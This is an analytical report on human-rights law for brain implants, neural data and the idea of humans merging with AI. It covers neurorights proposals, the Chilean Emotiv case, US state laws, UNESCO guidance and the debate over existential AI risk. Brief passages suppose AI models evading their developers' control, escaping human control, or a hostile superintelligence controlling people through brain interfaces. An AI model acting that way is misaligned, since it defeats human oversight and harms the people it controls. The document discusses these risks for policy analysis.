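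Yet all six technologies Le Déaut chose as examples work outside the body: self-driving cars, care robots, electronic coaches such as fitness trackers, AI that sorts people into categories, AI in courts, and augmented reality. He observed that bioethics and existing treaties had mostly dealt with invasive medical technology, while devices outside the body were also changing how people think and behave. His choice was sensible, but he therefore said little about what rights a person with a brain implant should have.

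One proposal in Le Déaut's conclusion bears directly on merger. He wrote that the law must enable people to resist pressure to adopt technologies that would improve their performance in sport, games and work. Suppose that an implant let some programmers work much faster, and employers began to prefer applicants who had one. A programmer who refused the surgery could lose her career even though no one had forced her to do anything. Her case would involve a victim, an employer and a state with a duty to protect her, and it would not depend on superintelligence or an answer to the puzzle about uploads.

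He also proposed "biodegradable rules", laws that parliaments would review regularly as technology changed. Lawmakers could then regulate an early implant without having to predict what its successors would do in thirty years.

On 28 April 2017 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe adopted the recommendation *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights*. The Assembly kept Le Déaut's passage on the "augmented" human being and declared that the new technologies affected "the fundamental concept of what characterises a human being", but it left out his proposal on pressure to accept enhancement. The new rights it recommended would let people refuse profiling, location tracking and manipulation by an electronic coach, and let elderly and disabled people choose a human carer over a robot. The Assembly's recommendations do not bind governments.

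Its members added to Le Déaut's draft the principle that a human being is always responsible for an act. The creators, owners and managers of an AI system cannot escape responsibility by saying that the system made its own decision. This principle is useful when a company's software harms a stranger, but it is harder to apply when the software is part of the person who acts. If an implant misreads a signal and moves a patient's robotic arm into a nurse, the responsible human being might be the patient, the surgeon or the programmer.

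The Assembly also wanted every intelligent machine to remain under human control, so that people could withdraw any power they had given it. For a care robot, that means an off switch. But switching off an implant that a paralysed man needs to speak would leave him unable to talk, so it matters a great deal who controls the switch.

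## 2017–2026: Human-rights law for devices that read or alter the brain

Since 2017 scholars, legislators and judges have been working out what protection people need when they use devices that read or alter the brain. Many use the term "neurorights" for rights that protect the brain and the mind. Headsets that record brain activity already raise questions about consent and privacy, so they don't have to decide whether people will one day merge with machines.

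### Four proposed rights

Much of the later debate starts from Ienca and Andorno's proposal in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (2017). Companies were already selling brain-reading headsets for games and self-monitoring, but international human-rights law did not explicitly mention neuroscience. Ienca and Andorno modelled their proposal on the legal response to genetics. Lawyers had adapted the rights to privacy and non-discrimination to genetic data, and a 1997 declaration on the human genome had recognised a new right not to know one's own genetic information.

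The legal scholar Christoph Bublitz defined cognitive liberty as the right to alter one's mental states with neurotechnology and the right to refuse to do so. Ienca and Andorno defend only the right to refuse. International law already protects freedom of thought, so they mainly add an explicit rule for devices that act directly on the brain. The right to alter one's mental states would matter more to someone who wants to merge with a machine, because it would limit a government's power to ban enhancement.

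Privacy law has traditionally protected information recorded outside the brain, such as in a letter, a medical file or a search history. A right to mental privacy would also cover the brain activity that produces the information. People normally keep secrets by choosing what to say, but they cannot filter their brain signals in the same way. These signals can also reveal who someone is. In one experiment, researchers recorded the brain responses of 45 volunteers as they read acronyms such as FBI and DVD, and a computer identified the volunteers from those responses with 94% accuracy.

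The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights already includes a right to mental integrity. Ienca and Andorno think the law treats this right mainly as a matter of mental health, and they want it to cover attacks through brain devices as well. Under their proposal, an act must meet three conditions to violate the right. It must directly manipulate a person's neural signals, lack that person's informed consent, and cause physical or psychological harm. A hacker who took over a Parkinson's patient's implant and damaged the surrounding tissue would meet all three.

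A right to psychological continuity would cover changes that do no obvious harm. In one study of patients treated with deep brain stimulation, more than half described feeling strange or unfamiliar to themselves after surgery, and one said, "I feel like a robot." Those patients had agreed to treatment, but if a stranger altered the settings of someone's implant to change their tastes or temper, the victim might feel well and still have lost something. The nearest existing protection is a right to identity, which the European Court of Human Rights derived from the right to private life.

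This right forbids other people to change someone without consent. Despite its name, it does not settle whether an upload or a heavily enhanced person is the same person as before. A man who agrees to an enhancement that remakes his character cannot claim that the right was violated, even if Schneider is right that he may not survive the change.

### Do existing rights already suffice?

Critics of new rights often warn of "rights inflation", meaning that governments may take all human rights less seriously if campaigners call everything desirable a human right. To screen out weak candidates, the international lawyer Philip Alston proposed that a new right should protect an important social value, fit existing law without merely repeating it, be able to win very wide international agreement, and be precise enough to create identifiable duties.

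Ienca and Andorno think their four rights meet the criteria for new human rights, but the case is stronger for some than for others. They accept that existing privacy law could in principle cover data decoded from a brain, so a right to mental privacy seems partly to repeat existing law. A right to psychological continuity is harder to define precisely. They would apply it to advertisers who flash images too briefly for viewers to notice. Ordinary advertising also changes people's preferences without their noticing, so a court would need a way to tell the two apart.

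Bublitz, whose definition of cognitive liberty they borrowed, is among those who doubt that new rights are necessary. The UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee's *Impact, opportunities and challenges of neurotechnology* (2024) summarises their view that courts should interpret existing rights broadly and governments should add detailed standards for applying them.

A new right to mental privacy could even protect people less than the existing right to freedom of thought. Suppose the police want to scan a murder suspect's brain for memories of the crime. Ienca and Andorno don't regard mental privacy as absolute. They see some good reasons to let a court order a painless scan in serious cases, though they leave open whether the scan would force suspects to incriminate themselves. Freedom of thought allows no exceptions under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and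 the Advisory Committee concludes that the authorities may not forcibly extract information from a detainee's mind.

That strategy works only if judges agree that a scan interferes with freedom of thought. The Advisory Committee admits that courts have rarely applied this right and that its scope is unclear. It responds by writing new standards for existing rights, using the four proposed rights as headings. In a 2025 resolution, the UN Human Rights Council welcomed the Committee's report and stressed the importance of "applying the existing human rights framework".

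### Chile and *Girardi v. Emotiv*

In October 2021, Chile amended the article of its constitution that protects life and physical and psychological integrity. The amendment requires science and technology to serve people, and requires legislators to regulate their use on human beings, with special protection for brain activity and the information that comes from it. It does not use the words "neurorights" or "mental privacy", so it left much to later legislation. The accompanying neurorights law was still a bill when Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri (2026) published a critical analysis of the reform.

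Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment, soon gave the courts a chance to apply it. He bought an Insight headset from the website of Emotiv, a San Francisco company, and received it in March 2022. The Supreme Court of Chile (2023) describes the headset as a wireless band with sensors that record the brain's electrical activity. Girardi accepted Emotiv's terms after creating an account and again after installing its software. Because he had chosen the free licence, he could not export his recordings, which Emotiv stored in its cloud.

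Girardi complained that this exposed him to hacking, surveillance, the sale of his brain data, and uses of it he had not agreed to. He also objected that Emotiv kept brain data for scientific and historical research even after a user closed an account. He asked the courts to make Emotiv delete his data, change its privacy policy for Chilean users, and stop selling the headset in Chile until it had done so.

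Emotiv replied that he had expressly consented, could withdraw his consent at any time, and had never asked it to delete anything. The company called the risks he raised hypothetical. It also said that it anonymised the data it used for research, and that this turned them into statistics that Chilean data-protection law did not cover.

On 9 August 2023 the Supreme Court overturned an earlier judgment and found for Girardi. On the data, it relied on a Chilean statute that requires prior, express and informed consent for scientific research on human beings. Emotiv's point about anonymity did not address whether he had agreed to the research. Accepting the terms for using a device does not make a customer a consenting research subject, so Emotiv needed separate consent that stated the purpose of the research.

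The judges also held that the authorities should have examined this kind of technology before anyone sold it in Chile. The customs service had found no import certificate for the headset, and the health authority had never assessed it. The Court concluded that Emotiv had violated Girardi's constitutional rights to physical and psychological integrity and to privacy.

The court ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data, and told the health and customs authorities to evaluate the headset and make sure that its sale, use and data handling complied with the law. It did not order the halt to sales or the new privacy policy that Girardi had requested. His lawyer, Moisés Sánchez, accepted that the ruling would not bar Emotiv from all business in Chile, according to BusinessLIVE's *Hands off my brainwaves* (2023).

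The Court did not decide whether the headset could reveal Girardi's thoughts, or find that anyone had misused his recordings. The deletion order covered only his data. Because the judges objected to the lack of specific consent, they did not bar Emotiv from keeping brain data for research if its customers clearly agreed.

Supporters of neurorights often cite the case, but it is weaker evidence for new rights than it appears, because the research-consent statute and the constitutional right to privacy both predate the 2021 amendment, and a court could have ordered deletion on those grounds alone. The amendment probably had more effect on how the judges treated risk. They called it a direct mandate of protection and wanted the state to anticipate the effects of such technology. Girardi won without showing concrete damage, whereas the European Court of Human Rights turned away the individual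 women in the Swiss climate case because the effects on them were not serious enough.

The health authority had already told the lower court that the headset needed no authorisation, and its review changed little, concluding in 2024 that the product fell outside the ordinary rules for medical devices. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile's Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* reports this outcome and points to a further gap concerning the conclusions companies draw about people's mental states. For example, an app could guess a user's mood from her typing without measuring her brain.

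### What counts as brain data

In the United States, which has no comprehensive federal privacy law, state legislatures have acted first. Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* counted five state laws by mid-2026 and a sixth awaiting the governor's signature in Delaware. In November 2026, Antonopoulos explained in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive people about their neural data, but cannot directly regulate medical devices.

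The first four U.S. states to protect neural data mostly extended consumer-privacy laws to treat it as "sensitive", according to *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (Collins, 2026). The UN and UNESCO, its agency for education, science and culture, have instead written guidance for governments.

| Law or text | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 | Neural data used for identification | Binding |
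| California, 2024 | Data from measuring the central or peripheral nervous system, unless inferred from non-neural information | Binding |
| Montana, 2025 | Data from measuring either system, but not from physical after-effects of neural activity | Binding |
| Connecticut, 2025 | Data from measuring the central nervous system | Binding, mostly since July 2026 |
| UN Advisory Committee report, 2024 | Devices that interact with the central nervous system; brain data include inferences drawn from them | Advice to the Human Rights Council and states |
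| UNESCO Recommendation, 2025 | Devices, systems and procedures that interact with the nervous system | Non-binding, in force since November 2025 |

These differences affect which products the laws cover. California's definition would cover data from a wristband that reads nerve signals in the arm, but Connecticut's would not, because it is limited to the central nervous system (Spivack and Victory, *Neural Data State Tracker Chart*, 2025). Colorado's law might not cover a headset used only for games, because its definition depends on identification (Arnold & Porter, *Neural Data Privacy Regulation*, 2025).

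Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) describes Montana's law as the most extensive of those four because it sets detailed rules on express consent for collecting neural data and using it in marketing and research. Yet a company that estimated a customer's stress from her breathing would hold no neural data under Montana's definition. UNESCO's member states tried to close this gap with their Recommendation, which, according to UNESCO, also applies to other data from which someone could infer a mental state.

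Vermont took a different approach in *H.814* (2026), which the governor approved on 18 May. It recognises individual rights to neural privacy, freedom of thought and protection from unauthorised manipulation of the brain. An earlier General Assembly text also listed cognitive liberty, which the final version replaced with non-discrimination in neurotechnology. Downs Rachlin Martin's *Data Privacy, Technology and AI* describes the result as a "statement" of rights.

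### Provisions on AI and enhancement

Laws in Colorado, California and Montana protect brain data but do not regulate the AI that interprets it, Sean Pauzauskie of the Neurorights Foundation says in Route Fifty's *States pass privacy laws to protect brain data collected by devices* (2025). As AI improves, it can extract more from old recordings. Cathy Kipp, who sponsored Colorado's law, asked what companies might be able to read in five years from data they collect today. Willett and colleagues' work on a speech implant gives her concern some support, because a better language model got more words out of old recordings.

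The Advisory Committee gives more attention to AI. It says mind-reading is not yet possible, but warns that companies and governments could combine AI with brain data to build psychological profiles and predict what people will do. It also criticises the national security exceptions in recent AI laws. According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, UNESCO's Recommendation says states should forbid recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see online, from using neural data to manipulate people. It also says states should ban the use of neurotechnology to market to people while they sleep.

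The Advisory Committee calls both the meaning of human "augmentation" and its scientific basis "highly speculative", but it still makes recommendations. It says that developers should put medical uses first, states should monitor the field, and armies should not force soldiers to accept devices that suppress empathy or the need for sleep.

UNESCO went further in November 2025. It asked states to prohibit direct or indirect pressure on anyone to use neurotechnology for enhancement, and to prohibit enhancements that undermine dignity, identity or equal opportunity. Le Déaut had proposed protection against such pressure in 2017, but the Council of Europe's Assembly dropped the proposal.

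Some American legislators want binding rules of this kind for workplaces. An Illinois bill, SB 2994, includes "mental augmentation" in its definition of neurotechnology and would forbid employers to require such a device as a condition of a job. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) describes both this bill and California's AB 1883, which in its original form banned workplace surveillance tools that collect neural data. Governor Gavin Newsom announced in *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) that he had signed AB 1883 on 30 September. In November, Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* credited California with breaking new ground on neural data in AI workplace surveillance.

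### When a company keeps a user's brain data

Suppose a woman closes her headset account and wants the company to delete three years of her brain recordings. Human-rights law is well suited to her case because she can name the company that holds her data and a court can order it to delete them. Another Illinois bill in Cooley's survey, HB 5179, shows how legislators could make this remedy practical. The company would have 30 days after she withdrew consent to delete the data and would have to tell everyone who had received them to do the same. If the company had shared the data unlawfully, the court would presume at least $10,000 in damage without requiring her to prove the harm.

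Consent protects users less than it seems to. Girardi accepted Emotiv's terms twice, and most customers would probably accept a third, more specific form just as quickly. The Advisory Committee doubts that buyers can give informed consent while the long-term effects of consumer devices are largely unknown. Users also cannot know what future AI will be able to infer from their recordings.

Removing a name from a file may not keep the person anonymous either, because the brain signals themselves may identify the person, as they did in the experiment with acronyms. If the company has already used the woman's recordings to train an AI model, deleting the files does not change the model.

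The problem is harder for someone with an implant. The speech device used by the man with ALS works only if its software keeps adjusting to his changing brain signals, so he cannot withhold his data and still talk. If he must accept the manufacturer's terms or lose his voice, his consent means very little. Limits on what the manufacturer may do with his data would protect him better. An Alabama bill from early 2026 moves in that direction by restricting companies to uses an average customer would reasonably expect, although a company could go further if it gave notice and a chance to object.

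### Unequal access to enhancement

Ienca and Andorno's list contains no right to obtain a brain device, but the NeuroRights Foundation promotes a rival list that includes "fair access to mental augmentation", along with rights to free will, mental privacy, personal identity, and protection from bias (*Neurorights vs. neuroprediction and lie detection*). *A Latin American perspective on neurodiplomacy* similarly argues that cognitive liberty should include equal access to neurotechnology, provided that the technology is ethical.

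The Advisory Committee would decide access by need. Once a device is safe and effective, it falls under the right to health, and people with disabilities have a particularly strong claim to assistive technology. Enhancement for healthy people has lower priority, even when its promoters describe it as a matter of equality. On this view, a paralysed woman who needs an implant to speak comes before a programmer who wants one to work faster.

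This is a sensible way to spend a limited health budget, but it does not help healthy people who fall behind. If rich programmers could buy an implant that made them much more productive, their poorer colleagues could not claim a medical need for one. A government could subsidise the implant, restrict it, or try to stop employers from rewarding its use. A subsidy would encourage healthy people to have brain surgery, while a restriction would provoke objections from anyone who believes in a right to alter one's own mind, the half of cognitive liberty that Ienca and Andorno left out. The Advisory Committee notes that international law does not currently grant this right, so those objectors would have a moral argument but not yet a legal one.

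The programmer who refuses the implant has better protection on paper. The Illinois bill would stop an employer from requiring one, but it would be less useful against an employer who simply promoted the fastest workers. UNESCO's wording about indirect pressure could cover that case, but the recommendation is non-binding, so she could not enforce it in court.

No such programmer exists yet, because current implants do not let healthy people outperform their colleagues. Legislators can still ban pressure to accept implants, since the ban does no harm if the devices never work. But these remedies suit modest advantages. If an implant made people 10% faster, a state could forbid employers to ask about it, just as Illinois already restricts their use of genetic information. That rule would not help if merged people became a million times more intelligent, as Kurzweil predicts, because employers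 could tell who had merged without asking. Unequal access would then decide who held political power as well as who got the good jobs, and people who had not merged would be in the position that Chalmers called inferiority, with other humans as their superiors.

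## 2023–2026: The distraction dispute and rights bodies on advanced AI

In 2018 several human-rights analysts passed over superintelligence because they thought it was far away. By 2023 some critics of the AI industry argued that talk of superintelligence does harm now, because it distracts from what companies are already doing and helps them escape responsibility. If they are right, analysts have a reason to leave out the merger claim regardless of how fast AI improves.

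### The reply to the pause letter

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 2,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Three days later, Gebru, Bender and colleagues replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023). Their well-known 2021 paper had compared language models to parrots because the models put words together by probability without understanding them.

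Gebru and colleagues objected that the letter focused on imaginary "powerful digital minds" and ignored harm that was already happening: companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data, synthetic media were spreading, and a few people were gaining great power. They wanted the law to make developers disclose their training data and answer for what their systems produce. They also thought that talk of digital minds misleads people about whom to blame: "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." A human-rights lawyer would agree, because a human-rights claim needs a duty-bearer.

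The merger claim comes into the dispute through the motives they attribute to the institute. They call it a longtermist organisation, meaning one that gives great weight to how present actions affect the far future. They associate it with a vision in which people become "radically enhanced posthumans" and create trillions of digital people. But the letter asked for a pause in training AI, which many people could support without wanting anyone to merge with a machine.

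Gebru and colleagues also overstate their case when they write that the letter addresses none of the ongoing harms. They count synthetic media among the neglected problems, yet they praise the letter's proposal for watermarks that would help people recognise such media. The letter also called for liability for harm caused by AI, which is close to what they wanted. Their criticism is stronger when it concerns the workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering violent material out of AI systems, because the letter did not mention them.

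### Gebru and Torres on the pursuit of AGI

In 2024 Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a longer account of why companies want to build AGI. They grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises their argument that these movements share members, rich backers and a belief that technology will bring either paradise or extinction. Gebru and Torres trace all seven, through transhumanism, to the early twentieth-century eugenics movement.

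Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a prominent member of Britain's Eugenics Society. This connection gives readers a reason to watch for old prejudices, such as ranking people's worth by their intelligence. Such prejudices would matter a great deal in a society where some people had enhanced their brains. But the connection isn't evidence about whether AI will surpass human ability or whether a brain implant will work.

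Gebru and Torres also argue that the idea of AGI serves companies, because a developer that warns of a future catastrophe can present itself as a safety organisation while selling unsafe products. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* adds that companies such as OpenAI revived interest in AGI in the 2010s and later made the term central to their marketing. These are good reasons to be suspicious of a company's forecasts, but a company can also profit from warning about a real danger, as vaccine makers do with influenza.

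Their best argument is that engineers can evaluate a system built for a specific application, but nobody can properly test an "undefined" system like AGI for safety. They make this argument in the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reposted. Regulators know what to check in Neuralink's implant because the company has to tell them which patients will receive it and what it is supposed to do for them, but the maker of a system that is supposed to do everything can't be that specific.

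Evaluators such as METR test general models for particular abilities, but they cannot test every use, and the number of uses grows as the systems become more capable. While most reasons for ignoring AGI weaken as AI improves, this limit on testing becomes a stronger reason to worry about how companies build it.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan objects that the acronym turns separate beliefs into a single ideology. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it will let people die whom it could have saved. Brennan accepts that the two share unstated assumptions, such as that the future will soon become very strange, just as Republicans and Democrats both take elections for granted. But an effective altruist may worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Similarly, someone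 who expects superhuman AI may not want to merge with it and may doubt that anyone could.

### Torres on the "merge"

In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres (2026) treats merger as a present danger. On 1 May 2026 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools that "augment and elevate people", not entities that replace them, but Torres doesn't believe him. In 2016 Altman told The New Yorker that he would love to have his brain uploaded, and he later signed up with Nectome, a company that hopes to preserve brains for that purpose.

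Torres argues that people have already begun to merge with machines, at school and in private life. Students who hand their thinking over to a chatbot have made it part of their minds, so losing it might feel like "a serious if reversible form of brain damage". Lonely people turn to AI companions. Torres thinks these changes, which seem minor individually, together prepare people to accept a world run by digital beings.

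Some of Torres's evidence is weak. Torres asked a class of 350 students to raise a hand if they knew of anyone in the class who had used AI to write a whole assignment, and two-thirds did. They could all have had the same student in mind. Torres also reports that 72% of American teenagers use AI for companionship, but the survey behind that figure counted anyone who had tried an AI companion even once.

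The larger difficulty is with the word "merge". Torres concedes that people have always joined themselves to tools, and that even the makers of the first stone tools were cyborgs of a sort. Torres's test is whether a technology improves human life or turns people into something else. By that test, a student who cheats on an essay may be learning less than she should, which is a serious matter, but she has not begun to merge because she is still as human as before.

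Torres is more persuasive on ownership. An uploaded mind would run on somebody's computers, and whoever owned them could switch the mind off, copy it or alter it, which is more power than any landlord or employer has ever had over a person. Torres expects billionaires to keep uploading for themselves and leave everyone else to be enslaved and then eliminated.

That prediction can come true only if every step of the merger claim succeeds, including the technology that Torres's allies dismissed as fantasy in 2023. Torres could reply that a false belief is dangerous if powerful people act on it. The harm would come from what those people build and whom they disregard in the process. Human-rights analysts can study that harm without deciding whether uploading is possible.

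### Present and future harms together

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) responds to a 2023 Nature editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it needs to be to justify precautions. He cites the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven after engineers had warned that cold would damage the rocket seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the real risk at about one in 100.

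Price suggests commercial aviation as a rough standard for AI that could threaten the whole species. Of about 36 million flights a year, perhaps three have serious accidents, or around one in 10 million. To dismiss the danger from AI, a person would have to believe the chance of disaster is even lower, and Price doubts that any of the critics are that confident.

He also asks why governments should not deal with present and future risks together, especially since choices made now may limit later ones. The two kinds of risk can share a cause, such as competition that leads companies to release models before testing them properly, and they can share a remedy. If the law required developers to report serious failures, the reports could help a patient injured by a faulty diagnostic system and also warn a government that models were evading their developers' control.

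Price's rule covers when to take a risk seriously, but not how much to spend on it. It also applies less strongly to merger than to superintelligence. If an AI escaped human control, there might be no time to respond, so precautions would have to be in place beforehand. Uploading would probably spread one operation at a time, at least at first, and a government could ban the procedure after seeing what happened to the first patients.

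AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that investigates automated decisions, takes a position between the two camps. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously but rejects AGI as the sole focus. They accept that work on present accountability and long-term safety could in theory help each other, but think cooperation breaks down when people multiply a small probability of extinction by an enormous number of future lives.

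If 10 trillion people could live in the future, lowering the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point counts as saving 10 billion lives, more than the number of people alive today. By this measure, it outweighs any case of wrongful arrest or discrimination. Under human-rights law, however, a state may not torture one prisoner no matter how many people would benefit.

The case for worrying about AI doesn't depend on counting future generations. In the survey of machine-learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. Five per cent of the present population is about 400 million people. Loi and colleagues object that such percentages are opinions, not measured frequencies like those of coin tosses. That is true, but the Challenger engineers had no large trials to rely on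 either, as Price points out, and they were right to speak up.

Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Whether people put AI ahead of climate change depends on whether they believe AI may kill everyone within 30 years, not on what they think about future generations.

AlgorithmWatch has two better arguments. One is that forecasters often treat AGI as inevitable, which leaves only the question of how to make it safe. Voters and governments might prefer to ask whether anyone should build it, and under what conditions. This objection holds even if AGI is close, because governments can still restrict a technology that companies could soon build.

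The other is that human-rights violations may themselves lead to catastrophe. They weaken democracy, and weak democracies may fail to cooperate against global threats. Loi and colleagues admit that researchers would have to test how common such chains of events are. If they are common, protecting people's rights now is also a precaution against superintelligence.

### Testing whether people get distracted

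In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction claim on members of the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. One group read five news items about AI threatening humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of The New York Times to keep the tone consistent.

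Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If doomsday stories distract people, those who read them should have rated immediate harms lower.

| Study | Participants | Rating of immediate harms | Effect of doomsday headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, February | 3,000 in the US | Capability, 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
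| 2, May | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Impact, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 2, May | Same | Likelihood, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 3, June | 4,800 in the US | Capability, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3, June | Same | Capability, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 3, June | Same | Impact, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| 3, June | Same | Likelihood, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The researchers adjusted their p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold about three of 69 tests would appear significant by chance alone.

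The only result that points towards distraction is the fall in perceived impact in the second study. It narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment and did not recur in the larger third study. The doomsday headlines did make people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. But in the third study, participants still thought that immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms.

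*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is false. Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems. Her participants read five short items and answered questions, which is very different from being exposed to years of news coverage.

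Stories about extinction may not hold the public's attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, argue that such stories have not produced lasting public pressure. In their message tests, concern rose more when people heard about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, the public is hard to distract with extinction stories, but Gebru and her allies were at least as worried about these stories distracting companies and governments.

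### Money, staff and political time

Survey participants can rate every danger nine out of ten, but institutions have limited money and staff. A foundation can't spend the same grant twice, and a ministry with six lawyers who understand AI has to decide what they will work on. An institution could therefore neglect present harms even if neither its staff nor the public had become less worried about them.

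As some evidence about institutions, Loi and colleagues cite the $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that grew out of the effective altruism movement, directed to AI safety research. That is a lot of money for one field, but it counts as a diversion only if some of it would otherwise have gone to work on present harms from AI. If the donors would have spent it on malaria nets instead, groups that investigate biased software lost no funding.

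They also describe a fellowship, funded by the same foundation, that placed a technology adviser with the American senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich became one of four senators who led a series of forums on AI policy in 2023. The fellowship is evidence that the foundation had access to an important office, but not that the Senate dropped other subjects. Only one of the nine forums was about doomsday scenarios, and the rest covered matters such as jobs, elections, privacy and copyright.

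Britain is a clearer example of a government choosing between subjects. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But ministers justified the change by citing crime, cyberattacks and weapons, not superintelligence, and other British regulators still deal with discrimination.

Settling the question would require tracking budgets and staff over several years. A researcher could check whether equality regulators opened fewer investigations into AI after governments set up safety institutes, and whether lawyers who had worked on biased software moved to jobs on extinction risk without being replaced. Until someone collects such figures, it is reasonable to suspect that institutions have been distracted, but doubtful that the public has.

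### A treaty that avoids predicting AI

The Council of Europe wrote rules for AI without taking a position on AGI. Its Framework Convention on AI, the first international treaty on AI and human rights, opened for signature in September 2024. The treaty defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content or decisions. According to the Council of Europe's *Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the drafters wanted a definition flexible enough to remain valid as technology changed.

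They seem to have succeeded. The definition does not depend on how intelligent a system is, so it covers a spam filter and would cover a superintelligence. It also covers the software in a speech implant, which takes in brain signals and infers words.

An uploaded mind would arguably fit the definition too, since it would be a machine-based system that took in information and made decisions. Under the treaty, the authorities would then supervise a former citizen as equipment. The European Convention on Human Rights might help the upload more, because its rights apply to "everyone" within a state's jurisdiction, which leaves more room for argument than the Universal Declaration's "all human beings".

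According to a draft summary in the Council of Europe's *Compilation of comments received* (2025), the treaty's rules apply to public authorities and to private firms acting for them. For other private firms, each state may either apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures". The treaty does not cover national defence or national security activities, although Czech officials asked the drafters to make clear that security agencies must still obey human-rights law.

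Research and development are also exempt, as long as the system has not been made available for use and testing does not threaten anyone's rights. This exemption matters for superintelligence because an intelligence explosion would begin inside a laboratory, before customers saw the systems. A lawyer could argue that a model is already in use if a company's own engineers rely on it every day, but the company would have an interest in disagreeing.

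The treaty also requires governments to consider whether some uses of AI need a ban or a moratorium. In a March 2024 resolution, which the Council of Europe also cites, the UN General Assembly had similarly called on states and others to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human-rights law or that put people's rights in too much danger. The resolution is not binding and does not cover military uses, but a government could apply it without first deciding whether a system counts as AGI.

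### What counts as foreseeable in the 2026 handbook

In April 2026 the Council of Europe published its handbook to help officials apply human-rights law to AI. It covers important uses of AI in public governance, "both current and reasonably foreseeable". The drafters had settled on that phrase by February 2025, before most of the recent acceleration in AI research, and did not need to revise it because what is foreseeable changes with the evidence. An AI agent that handles a whole asylum claim by itself would have seemed remote in 2018, but an immigration ministry should plan for one now.

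The handbook is organised by public service, from courts and policing to healthcare, schools and employment. Some parts of the merger claim fit this scheme. If a public hospital offers a paralysed woman a speech implant, the questions about consent and privacy belong under healthcare, or under employment if her employer wants access to the recordings. Uploading doesn't fit, because no public service offers it or has any prospect of doing so.

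According to the Council of Europe, an earlier plan for the handbook included a closing chapter on "emerging challenges", but the published version has no such chapter. An official considering superintelligence could start instead from the general principles, which include the idea that the European Convention is a "living instrument". The European Court of Human Rights introduced that idea in 1978, in the case of a 15-year-old boy whom an Isle of Man court had sentenced to be beaten with a birch rod. The judges held that they must read the Convention in the light of present-day conditions, and found the punishment degrading.

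The same doctrine lets judges apply a treaty from 1950 to a brain implant or an AI agent without waiting for governments to amend it. But it works only after somebody brings a case, so a court is badly placed to prepare a country for a harm that nobody has suffered yet.

### Writing about dignity after the singularity

Some rights-minded authors do discuss the singularity. Al-Rodhan (2026), writing from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, does so in *Artificial Superintelligence, Sentience, and Singularity*, though the Centre notes that his views are his own. He expects superintelligence, robotics, quantum computing and synthetic biology to converge on a hybrid civilisation that he calls "Homo HURAQUS". Human–machine hybrids might have far greater mental and sensory abilities than people do now. People enhanced by AI would gain power, while others could become economically redundant or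 politically marginal.

Al-Rodhan also warns that a hostile superintelligence might control people through brain–computer interfaces. Musk recommends such interfaces so that people can keep up with AI, but if Al-Rodhan is right, people without an implant would be safer from such control.

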